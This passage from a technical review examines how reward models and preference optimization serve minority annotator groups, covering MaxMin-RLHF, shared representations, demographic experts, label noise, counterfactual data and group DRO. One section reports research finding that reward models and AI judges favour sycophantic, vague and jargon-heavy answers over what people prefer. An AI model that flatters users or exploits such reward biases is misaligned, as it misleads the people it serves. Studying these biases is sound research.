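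Other, more realistic tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained all their weights. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, with responses paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
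| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

These results are weak evidence that explicit models should serve speakers of other dialects and languages better. They are relevant because dialect and translation change the words while mostly keeping the meaning. But on the rewritten chat responses, explicit models lost 9 points and implicit ones 4, so the explicit models stayed ahead because they were more accurate to begin with. In Gureja and colleagues' test of 23 languages, models with a trained head and models trained with DPO both lost more than 8 points on average.

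When the subject changed from chat in training to maths and code in testing, implicit models were 10 points more accurate than explicit models. Razin and colleagues don't explain why. An implicit model could therefore be the better choice for a developer whose worst group consists of programming questions, even if an explicit model would be better for a worst group that writes in a different dialect.

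Implicit models can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing them may not explain why implicit models are weaker. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The implicit model could not generate a single correct route, but it ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%.

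### A separate reward model for each group

A reward model that gives each response one score can't match both groups' preferences when they disagree about the same pair, whatever its base model, size or reward head. In the earlier 80–20 example, where the majority prefers A and the minority prefers B, a separate reward model for each group could match 90% of that group's labels.

Chakraborty and colleagues designed MaxMin-RLHF to do this even when nobody has recorded the annotators' groups. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator $a$ to the model that gives that person's choices the highest probability:

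$$u(a) = \arg\max_u \prod_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\,\in\,D_a} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_c) - r_u(x,y_r)\big)$$

$D_a$ is the set of pairs the annotator judged. Each model then trains on its assigned annotators' pairs, and the two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups, every annotator was in the right cluster after four rounds. The simulated groups were given distinct preferences, so real annotators would probably be harder to sort.

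The policy then trains on the objective

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. If A scores 1.1 for the majority and −1.1 for the minority, and B scores the reverse, the best policy under this objective chooses each half the time, and both groups get an average reward of zero. Separate reward models restore accuracy for both groups, but a single policy still can't satisfy both. The method is more useful when some response suits everyone. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and the policy learned to write short, positive reviews.

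The objective also compares scores from different reward models, but the Bradley-Terry loss leaves each model's zero point arbitrary. If one group's average reward is 2 and another's is 1, the algorithm focuses on raising the second group's reward. Subtracting 3 from all of the first group's scores would make the algorithm switch to that group, even though the group's preferences would be unchanged. Developers therefore need to give the scores a common reference point, for example by setting each group's average score for the original policy's responses to zero.

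Chakraborty and colleagues compared policies by having GPT-4 judge each policy's responses to 50 prompts against those of the original 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows win rates averaged over three pairs of simulated groups.

| Reward model used in training | Majority's win rate | Minority's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, groups at 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One model, groups at 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
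| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have used an even split of annotators, so the fair comparison is with the single model trained at 1:1. In that comparison, the minority's advantage is only 4 points. Each win rate is based on about 150 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

### Small groups and shared representations

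If each group has its own reward model, each model learns only from that group's pairs. With 10,000 pairs in total, a group that supplies 1% of them has 100. The theoretical bound on the error in a linear head's weights shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so it is about ten times as large for 100 pairs as for 10,000. Pooling the groups' pairs would avoid this shortage, but the resulting model would again favor the majority's preferences.

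Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, propose a compromise. They write group $u$'s head weights as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u, \qquad r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u \rangle$$

where $\phi$ is the hidden representation with $d$ entries, $B$ is a $d \times K$ matrix that all groups share, and $w_u$ contains $K$ mixing weights for group $u$. The columns of $B$ are meant to represent traits such as brevity or correctness, which groups value to different degrees. If $d$ is 1,000 and $K$ is 16, everyone's pairs help to learn the 16 traits, and the small group's pairs only need to determine 16 mixing weights instead of 1,000 head weights.

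Mukherjee and colleagues compared this with separate heads on two tasks, using simulated groups whose membership they knew. In the first, the majority wanted short film reviews, and the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also cared about length. In the second, which used school maths problems, both groups gave some weight to correctness, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed ones. They trained policies on the worst-group objective and scored the responses by the minority's true preferences.

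| Minority share | Reviews: separate heads | Reviews: shared matrix | Maths: separate heads | Maths: shared matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. On reviews, the shared matrix was better at every minority share, and its advantage was largest at 1%. On maths, it was well ahead when the minority was small but behind at 15% and 20%. The shared matrix's maths score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share grew, though more data shouldn't lower it. The published error ranges are at most 0.004 on maths, so they probably leave out variation between training runs.

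In a third test, on helpful and harmless dialogue, the minority's score at a 1% share rose from −0.038 to 0.017. This is weaker evidence because the error range on the −0.038 score was 0.024.

The paper's theory doesn't explain the gains. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for every group that falls with the total number of pairs $N$, rather than with the group's own number of pairs $N_u$. But these experiments had two groups and at least two columns in $B$. Each group could use only its own column, which would contain that group's ideal weights. The shared design can therefore represent any pair of separate heads, and its best fit to the data is the same as fitting them separately. The minority's weights would then depend only on the minority's pairs, so the bound can't be right in that case.

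The benefit probably arises because the majority's pairs update $B$ throughout training, so the minority's head may start to use helpful features before it has seen many pairs of its own. A separate head with 100 pairs gets few updates in the same number of passes through the data. The design should have a clearer statistical advantage when there are many more groups than columns, since the groups then have to share traits. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test this.

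### Experts for demographic groups

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model called DEM-MoE that gives more of the network to group differences. Its input $x$ combines representations of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics. A small gate uses that input to choose two or three subnetworks, called experts, and the model combines their outputs:

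$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b), \qquad h = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} p_j\, f_j(x)$$

Here $f_j$ is expert $j$ and $p_j$ is its weight. A final linear layer turns $h$ into a predicted rating. There are as many experts as demographic groups, but the model learns which experts to use for whom, so people in different groups can share experts where their judgments are similar.

Xu and colleagues tested DEM-MoE on five datasets of individual ratings. On the largest, with toxicity ratings from about 17,000 people, it had the lowest average error for every demographic group. It also did well on offensiveness and on doctor–patient communication, where annotators disagreed a lot. On a chatbot safety dataset, where demographics predicted little of the variation, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. It received the demographics as text but made little use of them.

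These results may not carry over to preference pairs. If one person rates everything a point higher than another, a model that learns this will predict their ratings more accurately, but it won't get better at predicting which of two responses either person prefers. Some of the gain could also come from recognising individuals, since 85% to 92% of annotators in four of the datasets appeared in both training and test data. The toxicity result is the most convincing because only 40% of its annotators appeared in both.

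### What the system must know about the user

Training a single policy for the worst group requires group information about the annotators, but the trained policy can be used without group information about its users. A system with several reward heads, however, needs a way to determine which head to apply when scoring responses for a particular user.

| Design | Information needed in training | Information needed to score for one user |
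|---|---|---|
| One shared score | None | None |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Each annotator's group, or enough choices to infer it | The user's group, or some past choices |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Each annotator's group, or enough choices to infer it | The user's group, or some past choices |
| DEM-MoE | Each annotator's identity and demographics | The user's demographics, and ideally past ratings |

When groups differ sharply, a few choices can be enough to identify a user's group. In the 80–20 example, a new user has a 20% chance of being in the minority. Minority members are nine times as likely as majority members to prefer the B-like response in a pair, so if the user prefers it in two separate pairs, that chance rises to 95%. If the groups preferred their favourites only 60% of the time instead of 90%, it would take about 54 choices on average to get equally strong evidence.

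## Which data choices help or harm the worst group?

A reward model with a separate head for each group still learns only from the preference pairs that developers give it. Developers decide who judges the responses, which responses they see, how to treat doubtful labels, and whether to add pairs aimed at a known weakness. Few studies of these choices report accuracy for the worst group, though some give enough detail to calculate it.

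### More people or more varied responses

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators, hired through a data-labelling platform, chose the best of four responses to preset prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and a subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The median annotator held 26 conversations, compared with 6 in the PRISM dataset. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same responses.

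To measure a group's accuracy more precisely, it is better to recruit more people than to collect more comparisons from each person. If the correlation between one person's outcomes is 0.075, as in the earlier discussion of the PRISM dataset, 670 comparisons from 10 people give about the same precision as 113 independent comparisons, while 670 from 67 people give the same precision as 400.

The choice of responses also matters for learning what a group prefers. Before collecting the dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the same five countries. Most of the prompts came with responses that differed along one of two dimensions from research on global values: traditional versus secular, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. Choices varied widely within each country, but these dimensions explained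 little of the difference between countries. Recruiting from more countries therefore doesn't necessarily add more disagreement along these dimensions, and accuracy figures by country can hide the disagreement within each one.

The 21 language models in the study varied much less than people did. In English, they nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers. On average, four responses sampled independently from one model included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

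A person who would prefer a traditional answer can't show it if none of the four responses is traditional. Out of 1,000 sets of responses, about 150 would include a traditional answer under independent sampling and 600 under the new method. A developer who kept independent sampling would need four times as many judgments to get the same number of sets that include a traditional answer.

To test whether this affects learning, Zhang and colleagues paired prompts from the PRISM dataset with responses from three sources: independent samples from one Llama model, the original answers from 21 models, and varied answers from one Llama model. GPT-4o chose the response that better matched a given value, such as "traditional", and the researchers trained language models on those choices. Models trained on the varied answers beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with only about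 half the time for models trained on either of the other sources. Results improved for all four values, including the two that ordinary sampling rarely covers.

This experiment varied the responses but not the number of people, since GPT-4o supplied all the labels and also judged the results. It shows that adding annotators helps little when the responses don't differ in ways they care about, but it doesn't show how much they help otherwise. Researchers could test this on Community Alignment by training reward models on equal numbers of comparisons from 300 and 3,000 people, then measuring accuracy for each group.

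More varied responses can also make a pooled reward model look worse by exposing existing mistakes that the old pairs rarely revealed. Suppose a model predicts a minority's preferences correctly on 80% of the pairs where the groups agree and 10% of the pairs where they disagree. If the groups disagree on a tenth of the pairs, the model's accuracy for the minority is 73%. If varied responses raise that share to 40%, its accuracy is 52%.

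### Labels that favour surface features

Training on preference labels can also make a reward model give higher scores for features that people don't care about. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness.

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the results to weaken it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote set the label. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those required technical knowledge.

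Four reward models trained on the Skywork dataset disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations on average. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only 12.6% for structure, because people chose structured answers about as often as the models did. Three language models acting as judges instead favored sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

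Some of the disagreement comes from unreliable human labels. The published agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on about 16% of the length pairs, roughly what random choice would produce. The vagueness result is more trustworthy because the judges were unanimous on about 57% of those pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. By the earlier calculation for length, these rates would justify adding 0.64 to a response's score for structure and 0.18 for jargon. The imbalance for jargon is small, yet the models' choices about jargon differed from people's more than half the time. For vagueness, the correlation with people's choices was about the same in the training pairs as in the test, so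 a simple imbalance in the labels doesn't explain why the models favored vague answers so much more than people did.

To correct the models, the researchers used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response in training pairs where neither response had it. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs per feature, and added some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon features.

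| Feature | Change in how often models chose the version with the feature (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

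Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. Vagueness and jargon had been the two worst features, so the worst case also improved. Sycophancy, at 44.4%, is probably now the worst of the five features.

The main risk of this method, as the results for structure illustrate, is that the model learns to penalise a feature instead of ignoring it, because the response with the feature loses in every counterfactual pair. Out of 1,000 training pairs in which only one response is structured, the structured response wins 655, so adding 310 pairs in which it loses would balance the labels. Adding more than that would teach the model that structure is bad, even though people in this study liked it. Developers could reduce this risk by adding the feature to the chosen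 response in some of the new pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured disagreement separately for each feature but not for each group of people. They treated the majority vote as correct, so a minority who prefer technical language would count as mistaken, and correcting for jargon could make the reward model worse for them.

### Errors in the labels

Annotators are not always sure of their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers. In four of each person's 20 trials, the website then presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain why. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but 91% isn't an error rate for preference labels, because the site had already recorded the original choice.

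Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. For a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, 20% by 2.5, and 30% by 4.5. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, accuracy dropped to chance. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at a swap rate of about 16% for this model and 33% for one with 2 billion parameters.

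The earlier 80–20 example shows why accuracy and score gaps respond so differently. If people prefer response A with probability 0.9, swapping 20% of the labels has the same effect as a fifth of the annotators preferring B. The swaps roughly halve the ideal score gap, but A still scores higher. Random swaps can't reverse the ideal ranking until they affect more than half the labels, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the ranking is worse.

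With limited data, though, the same error rate does much more harm to a small group. In the earlier example of a group in which 70% prefer A, the majority of 25 labels will favour B only about 2% of the time. Swapping 30% of the labels raises this risk to about 21%. With 400 labels, the same swap rate leaves the risk below 0.1%. Errors spread evenly across a dataset could therefore leave average accuracy almost unchanged while making the model unreliable for a group with few pairs.

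Swapped labels also increased reliance on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, the ordinary correlation was only 0.15, though Wu also reports a rank correlation of 0.39. The rise may have occurred because noise hides subtle signs of quality more than it hides simple cues such as length. If so, accuracy should fall most on pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, but Wu did not measure those pairs separately.

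Wu tested errors concentrated in one part of the data by swapping either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal and reversed 40% of the smaller model's rankings relative to the clean model. Swapping the pairs with the largest gaps reversed 23%, close to the 20% from random swaps at the same rate.

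This result is surprising because reversing a pair that people decide 55–45 should change little, while reversing one they decide 90–10 gives the model a strong false signal. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute more to learning, but a clear pair with its label swapped also has a large prediction error, so it should change the model's weights substantially. The finding should be replicated before developers use it to decide which labels to check. The pairs were also grouped by score gap, not by annotator or language, so the worst-served people could be in either part.

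Removing suspected errors can also harm a minority. In the earlier 80–20 example, 26% of all labels favour B. Minority members following their usual preference supply 18 of those percentage points, and the other 8 come from majority members departing from theirs. If a developer deleted every label for B as a mistake, 69% of the deleted labels would be genuine minority preferences. Asking the same people to judge some pairs twice would help separate errors, which tend not to recur, from stable disagreement.

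### Examples from related languages

When a group has too little data, developers may be able to borrow data from a similar group. Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RELIC* for Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages with little training text available. They translated three preference datasets into these languages and tested two reward models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Without the borrowed data, both models often performed close to chance.

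The method, Relic, adds examples to the reward model's input and leaves its weights alone. For each response, a search model called a retriever selects pairs of examples from better-resourced languages such as Hindi and Bengali. Each pair contains one good and one bad response. To train the retriever, the researchers give it labelled responses in the low-resource language and teach it to find the example pair $e$ that maximises

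$$l \cdot r\big([e, x],\, y\big)$$

where $l$ is 1 if response $y$ is good and −1 if it is bad. The best examples are therefore those that raise the score of a good response or lower the score of a bad one.

The paper gives accuracy for each language, so the worst one can be compared with the average.

| Dataset and reward model | Average of four languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 8B | 52.1% → 68.2% | 43.8% → 62.8% |
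| PKU-SafeRLHF, 3B | 52.8% → 64.5% | 51.9% → 59.9% |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, 8B | 55.2% → 66.2% | 50.1% → 62.9% |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, 3B | 53.7% → 65.7% | 51.1% → 63.5% |
| WebGPT, 8B | 49.9% → 61.7% | 45.9% → 57.9% |
| WebGPT, 3B | 52.3% → 63.5% | 46.5% → 59.7% |

Accuracy in the worst language rose by 8 to 19 points in all six cases, about as much as average accuracy did. Examples alone were not enough, because randomly chosen ones made little consistent difference and choosing them by similarity lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Santali dialogue from 61.0% to 54.7%.

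Some of the gains may come from the retriever distinguishing good responses from bad ones, rather than from the reward model processing the language better. The retriever uses the response as well as the prompt to select examples, so the two responses in a pair get different ones. Because it was trained on labelled responses, it could select examples that raise the better response's score. Scoring both responses with the same examples would show how much of the improvement remains.

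### Searching for a model's own mistakes

Counterfactual pairs require developers to know which feature is misleading the model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, which uses the reward model to find its own failures.

The researchers start with the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss. For each pair, a language model trained on the preference data writes a new good response one token at a time. At each step it picks, from its most likely next tokens, one that leads to a low reward. The choice also depends on a term meant to keep the text fluent. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, writes a bad response in the same way but aims for a high reward. If the reward model prefers the original bad response to the new good one, or the new bad response to the original good one, the researchers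 add that pair to the training data with the correct ranking.

The additions increase the training data by about 10%, since each selected pair can produce two new ones. Pathmanathan and Huang retrained the reward model from scratch, then altered test responses by adding unnecessary words, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, the alterations lowered the retrained models' accuracy less than the original models', though capitalisation was a slight exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so both falls are within the margin of error.

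These tests divide the data by how the researchers altered the text, and the main results don't cover annotator groups, dialects or languages. The misspelling test is the closest to dialect, but it changes only harmful words. The method starts from pairs that the model already ranks confidently, and few of those are likely to come from a group it serves badly. The language model that writes the good responses learned from pooled preferences, so those responses will usually reflect what the majority prefers.

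### Matching the data to the cause

The table sets out which causes of a gap each choice can address, and whether the experiments above measured a worst group.

| Data choice | Too little data | Shortcuts | Disagreement | Worst group measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More annotators from the group | Yes, if the responses differ in ways they care about | Only if their pairs contradict the shortcut | Reveals it, but one score still can't fit both sides | No |
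| More varied responses | Yes, by making each judgment more informative | Not tested | Makes each side's preferences learnable, but separately | By value, with simulated labels |
| Counterfactual pairs | No | Yes, for a known feature | No, and they can impose the majority's taste | By feature, not by people |
| Fewer label errors | Yes, especially for small groups | Possibly, by reducing reliance on length | No, and filtering can delete minority preferences | No |
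| Examples from related languages | Yes | Not tested | No | Yes, among four languages |
| Searching for the model's mistakes | Not tested | Probably, including unknown ones | No | By type of alteration, not by people |

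## Can training with group labels protect the worst group?

If developers know which group each preference pair came from, they can also change the training objective, without collecting any new data. Instead of the mean loss over all pairs, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ are the model's parameters and $L_g$ is the mean loss on group $g$'s examples. For a reward model, the loss would be the Bradley-Terry loss.

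### How group DRO works

Training only on the current worst group at each step can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to one, and adjust the weights gradually. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
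3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model by gradient descent, with the gradient multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.3 and 0.9. With a step size of 1, updating both weights gives

$$q_1 = \frac{0.5\,e^{0.3}}{0.5\,e^{0.3} + 0.5\,e^{0.9}} \approx 0.35, \qquad q_2 = \frac{0.5\,e^{0.9}}{0.5\,e^{0.3} + 0.5\,e^{0.9}} \approx 0.65$$

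The second group now has almost twice as much influence on the model as the first. If the losses stayed the same, another update would give weights of 0.23 and 0.77. With a step size of 0.01, the change from 0.5 to 0.65 would take 100 updates. The method adds less than 5% to training time.

A simpler alternative is to give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on their image and text tasks. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

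| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Fixed weights did nearly as well on the image tasks but failed on MultiNLI, probably because they overemphasised the rarest group. Group DRO adjusts its weights to each group's difficulty instead of its size, and small groups aren't always difficult.

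### Why the model must not fit everything

A large network can fit every training example, including those in the smallest group. All the training losses are then close to zero, so group DRO has no worst group to prioritize, even if the network does badly on new examples from one group. Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty on large parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual, and separately with early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every example. The table shows worst-group test accuracy under ordinary training, then under group DRO.

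| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits nearly everything | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

Without these limits, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. When a network can't fit all its training data, the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Ordinary training keeps average accuracy high by sacrificing accuracy on the worst group. With the strong penalty, ordinary training reached 97.6% accuracy on the Waterbirds training images overall but only 35.7% on the worst group, which is why worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%.

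Reward models can have the same problem. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these models memorise pairs that go against their general rules. If a developer used group DRO over many passes through the data, every group's training loss could approach zero without any improvement on new pairs. Measuring each group's accuracy on held-out pairs would show when to stop training.

Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test data. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.2 to the loss of a group of 100 examples and 0.02 to that of a group of 10,000. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds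 from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set $C$ too high, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

### Groups with noisy labels

Group DRO assumes that a high loss means the model could do better, but with preference data it may just mean that the labels are inconsistent. Suppose one group's annotators pick the better response 95% of the time and another group's 70% of the time. Even with ideal scores, the losses are 0.20 and 0.61. With a step size of 0.1, the noisier group would have 98% of the weight after 100 updates to each group, even though the model can't reduce that group's loss any further.

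The cleaner group could suffer, because the worst-group loss is 0.61 whether the cleaner group's loss is 0.20 or 0.60, and the objective gives no incentive to lower it. At 0.60, the gap between the better and worse responses' scores would be about 0.2 instead of the ideal 2.9, and small errors on new pairs could easily reverse the ranking. Developers could reduce this problem by training a separate model on each group and subtracting its held-out loss from the group's loss, so that the group weights respond only to avoidable error. For a small group, though, that held-out estimate would be unreliable.

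Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) argue in *STaR-DRO* that standard group DRO reacts to chance variation between training batches and puts weight on groups that aren't persistently hard. They fine-tuned four Llama language models to classify passages in messages between patients and clinicians. On the three smaller models, group DRO lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) by 1.9 points on the main categories and 1.6 on the subcategories, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

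Their own version tracks a moving average of each group's loss and gives extra weight only to groups that remain hard, without lowering the weight of the others. It improved the F1 scores of all four models, by about 1 point on average. The experiment used only 448 training messages and no preference pairs, so the results may not carry over to reward models.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

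Ramesh and colleagues apply group DRO to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and call the method Group Robust Preference Optimization (GRPO). The same abbreviation is widely used for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm in which a "group" is a set of responses to the same prompt, not a set of people.

The loss is the highest DPO loss of any group:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{D_g}\left[-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x_g)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x_g)}\right)\right]$$

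$D_g$ is the group's set of pairs, and $x_g$ is the prompt with the group's name or number attached. Because the input includes the group, the model can rank responses differently for different groups, so disagreement between groups doesn't push the scores of two responses closer together as it would with one shared score. But the system then needs each user's group label when it answers.

When the prompt includes the group, ordinary DPO could reach the lowest possible loss for every group at once, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The worst-group loss can therefore help only when the data, the model's flexibility or the length of training is limited.

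Training draws pairs in proportion to group size, so the method scales up the weight updates for small groups:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the group's weight, $N_g$ is its number of pairs and $N$ is the total. A group with 1% of the pairs gets about one update in 100, but each counts 100 times as much. This scaling is fair to groups of different sizes on average, but it makes a small group's weight sensitive to single labels. With a step size of 0.01, one pair with a loss of 2 would multiply that group's weight by about 7.4 before rescaling. The same pair from a group with half the data would multiply its weight by only 1.04.

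### Trading average for worst-group performance

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that minimising only the worst group's loss can harm average performance. They propose a compromise:

$$\mathcal{L}_\chi = (1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

The developer chooses the fixed group weights $\mu_g$ and a number $\chi$ between 0 and 1. For two groups with losses of 0.3 and 0.9 and equal fixed weights, the objective is 0.6 at $\chi = 0$, 0.75 at $\chi = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $\chi = 1$. At $\chi = 0.5$, each group's total weight is at least 0.25, so a noisy group can receive at most 0.75. Ramesh and colleagues leave the best value of $\chi$ to later work.

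Protecting the worst group doesn't always lower average accuracy. If a minority supplies 10% of the test pairs and its accuracy rises by 20 points, the average rises unless the majority loses more than 2.2 points. A trade-off is most likely when groups disagree about the same responses and the model can't tell who is asking. When a group does badly because the model relies on a shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds, the model can improve on that group by learning what actually determines the label. Even so, group DRO lowered average accuracy slightly in all three of Sagawa and colleagues' tasks, because a shortcut helps on most examples.

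### Experiments with groups of people

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their robust method on 300 artificial preference pairs from two groups. The groups differed in size, in how easy their responses were to tell apart, or in both. The robust method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO in every case. Its advantage over fixed weights was smallest when the groups differed only in size, because fixed weights already correct for size.

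They then fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the chosen response was the most popular answer, and the rejected response was another option picked at random. Both the robust and the ordinary version used a squared loss with a fixed target for the gap between the two responses, because the DPO loss can keep widening the gap. Over five runs, the robust version had higher worst-group accuracy and smaller differences in loss between countries than the ordinary version.

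The model did worst on the second and fifth groups. If the numbering follows the paper's order of countries, these are Egypt, with 570 questions, and Japan, with 712, the most of any country. Fixed weights based on size would then have reduced Japan's influence, even though the model was doing badly on it.

The choice of groups also determines who gets protection. Here, people who disagree with most of their compatriots have no influence, because the label is always their country's most popular answer. Even with individual labels, a country's average accuracy can hide low accuracy for a minority. Suppose a model is 85% accurate for four-fifths of a country and 40% accurate for a religious minority that makes up the remaining fifth. The country's overall accuracy is 76%. If another country has 74% accuracy and a higher loss, group DRO will shift weight towards that country and away from the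 minority.

Smaller groups would reveal the problem but make the weights noisier. Dividing the 1,500 people in the PRISM dataset by nine locations and ten religious categories would create 90 groups averaging 17 people each, and some would be empty.

A later test adds little evidence. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 359 pairs of answers about EU financial regulation. On 100 new questions, the model scored 2.06 out of 5 when trained with Group Robust Preference Optimization and 2.09 when trained with DPO, with equally accurate citations. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the method helped the worst group.

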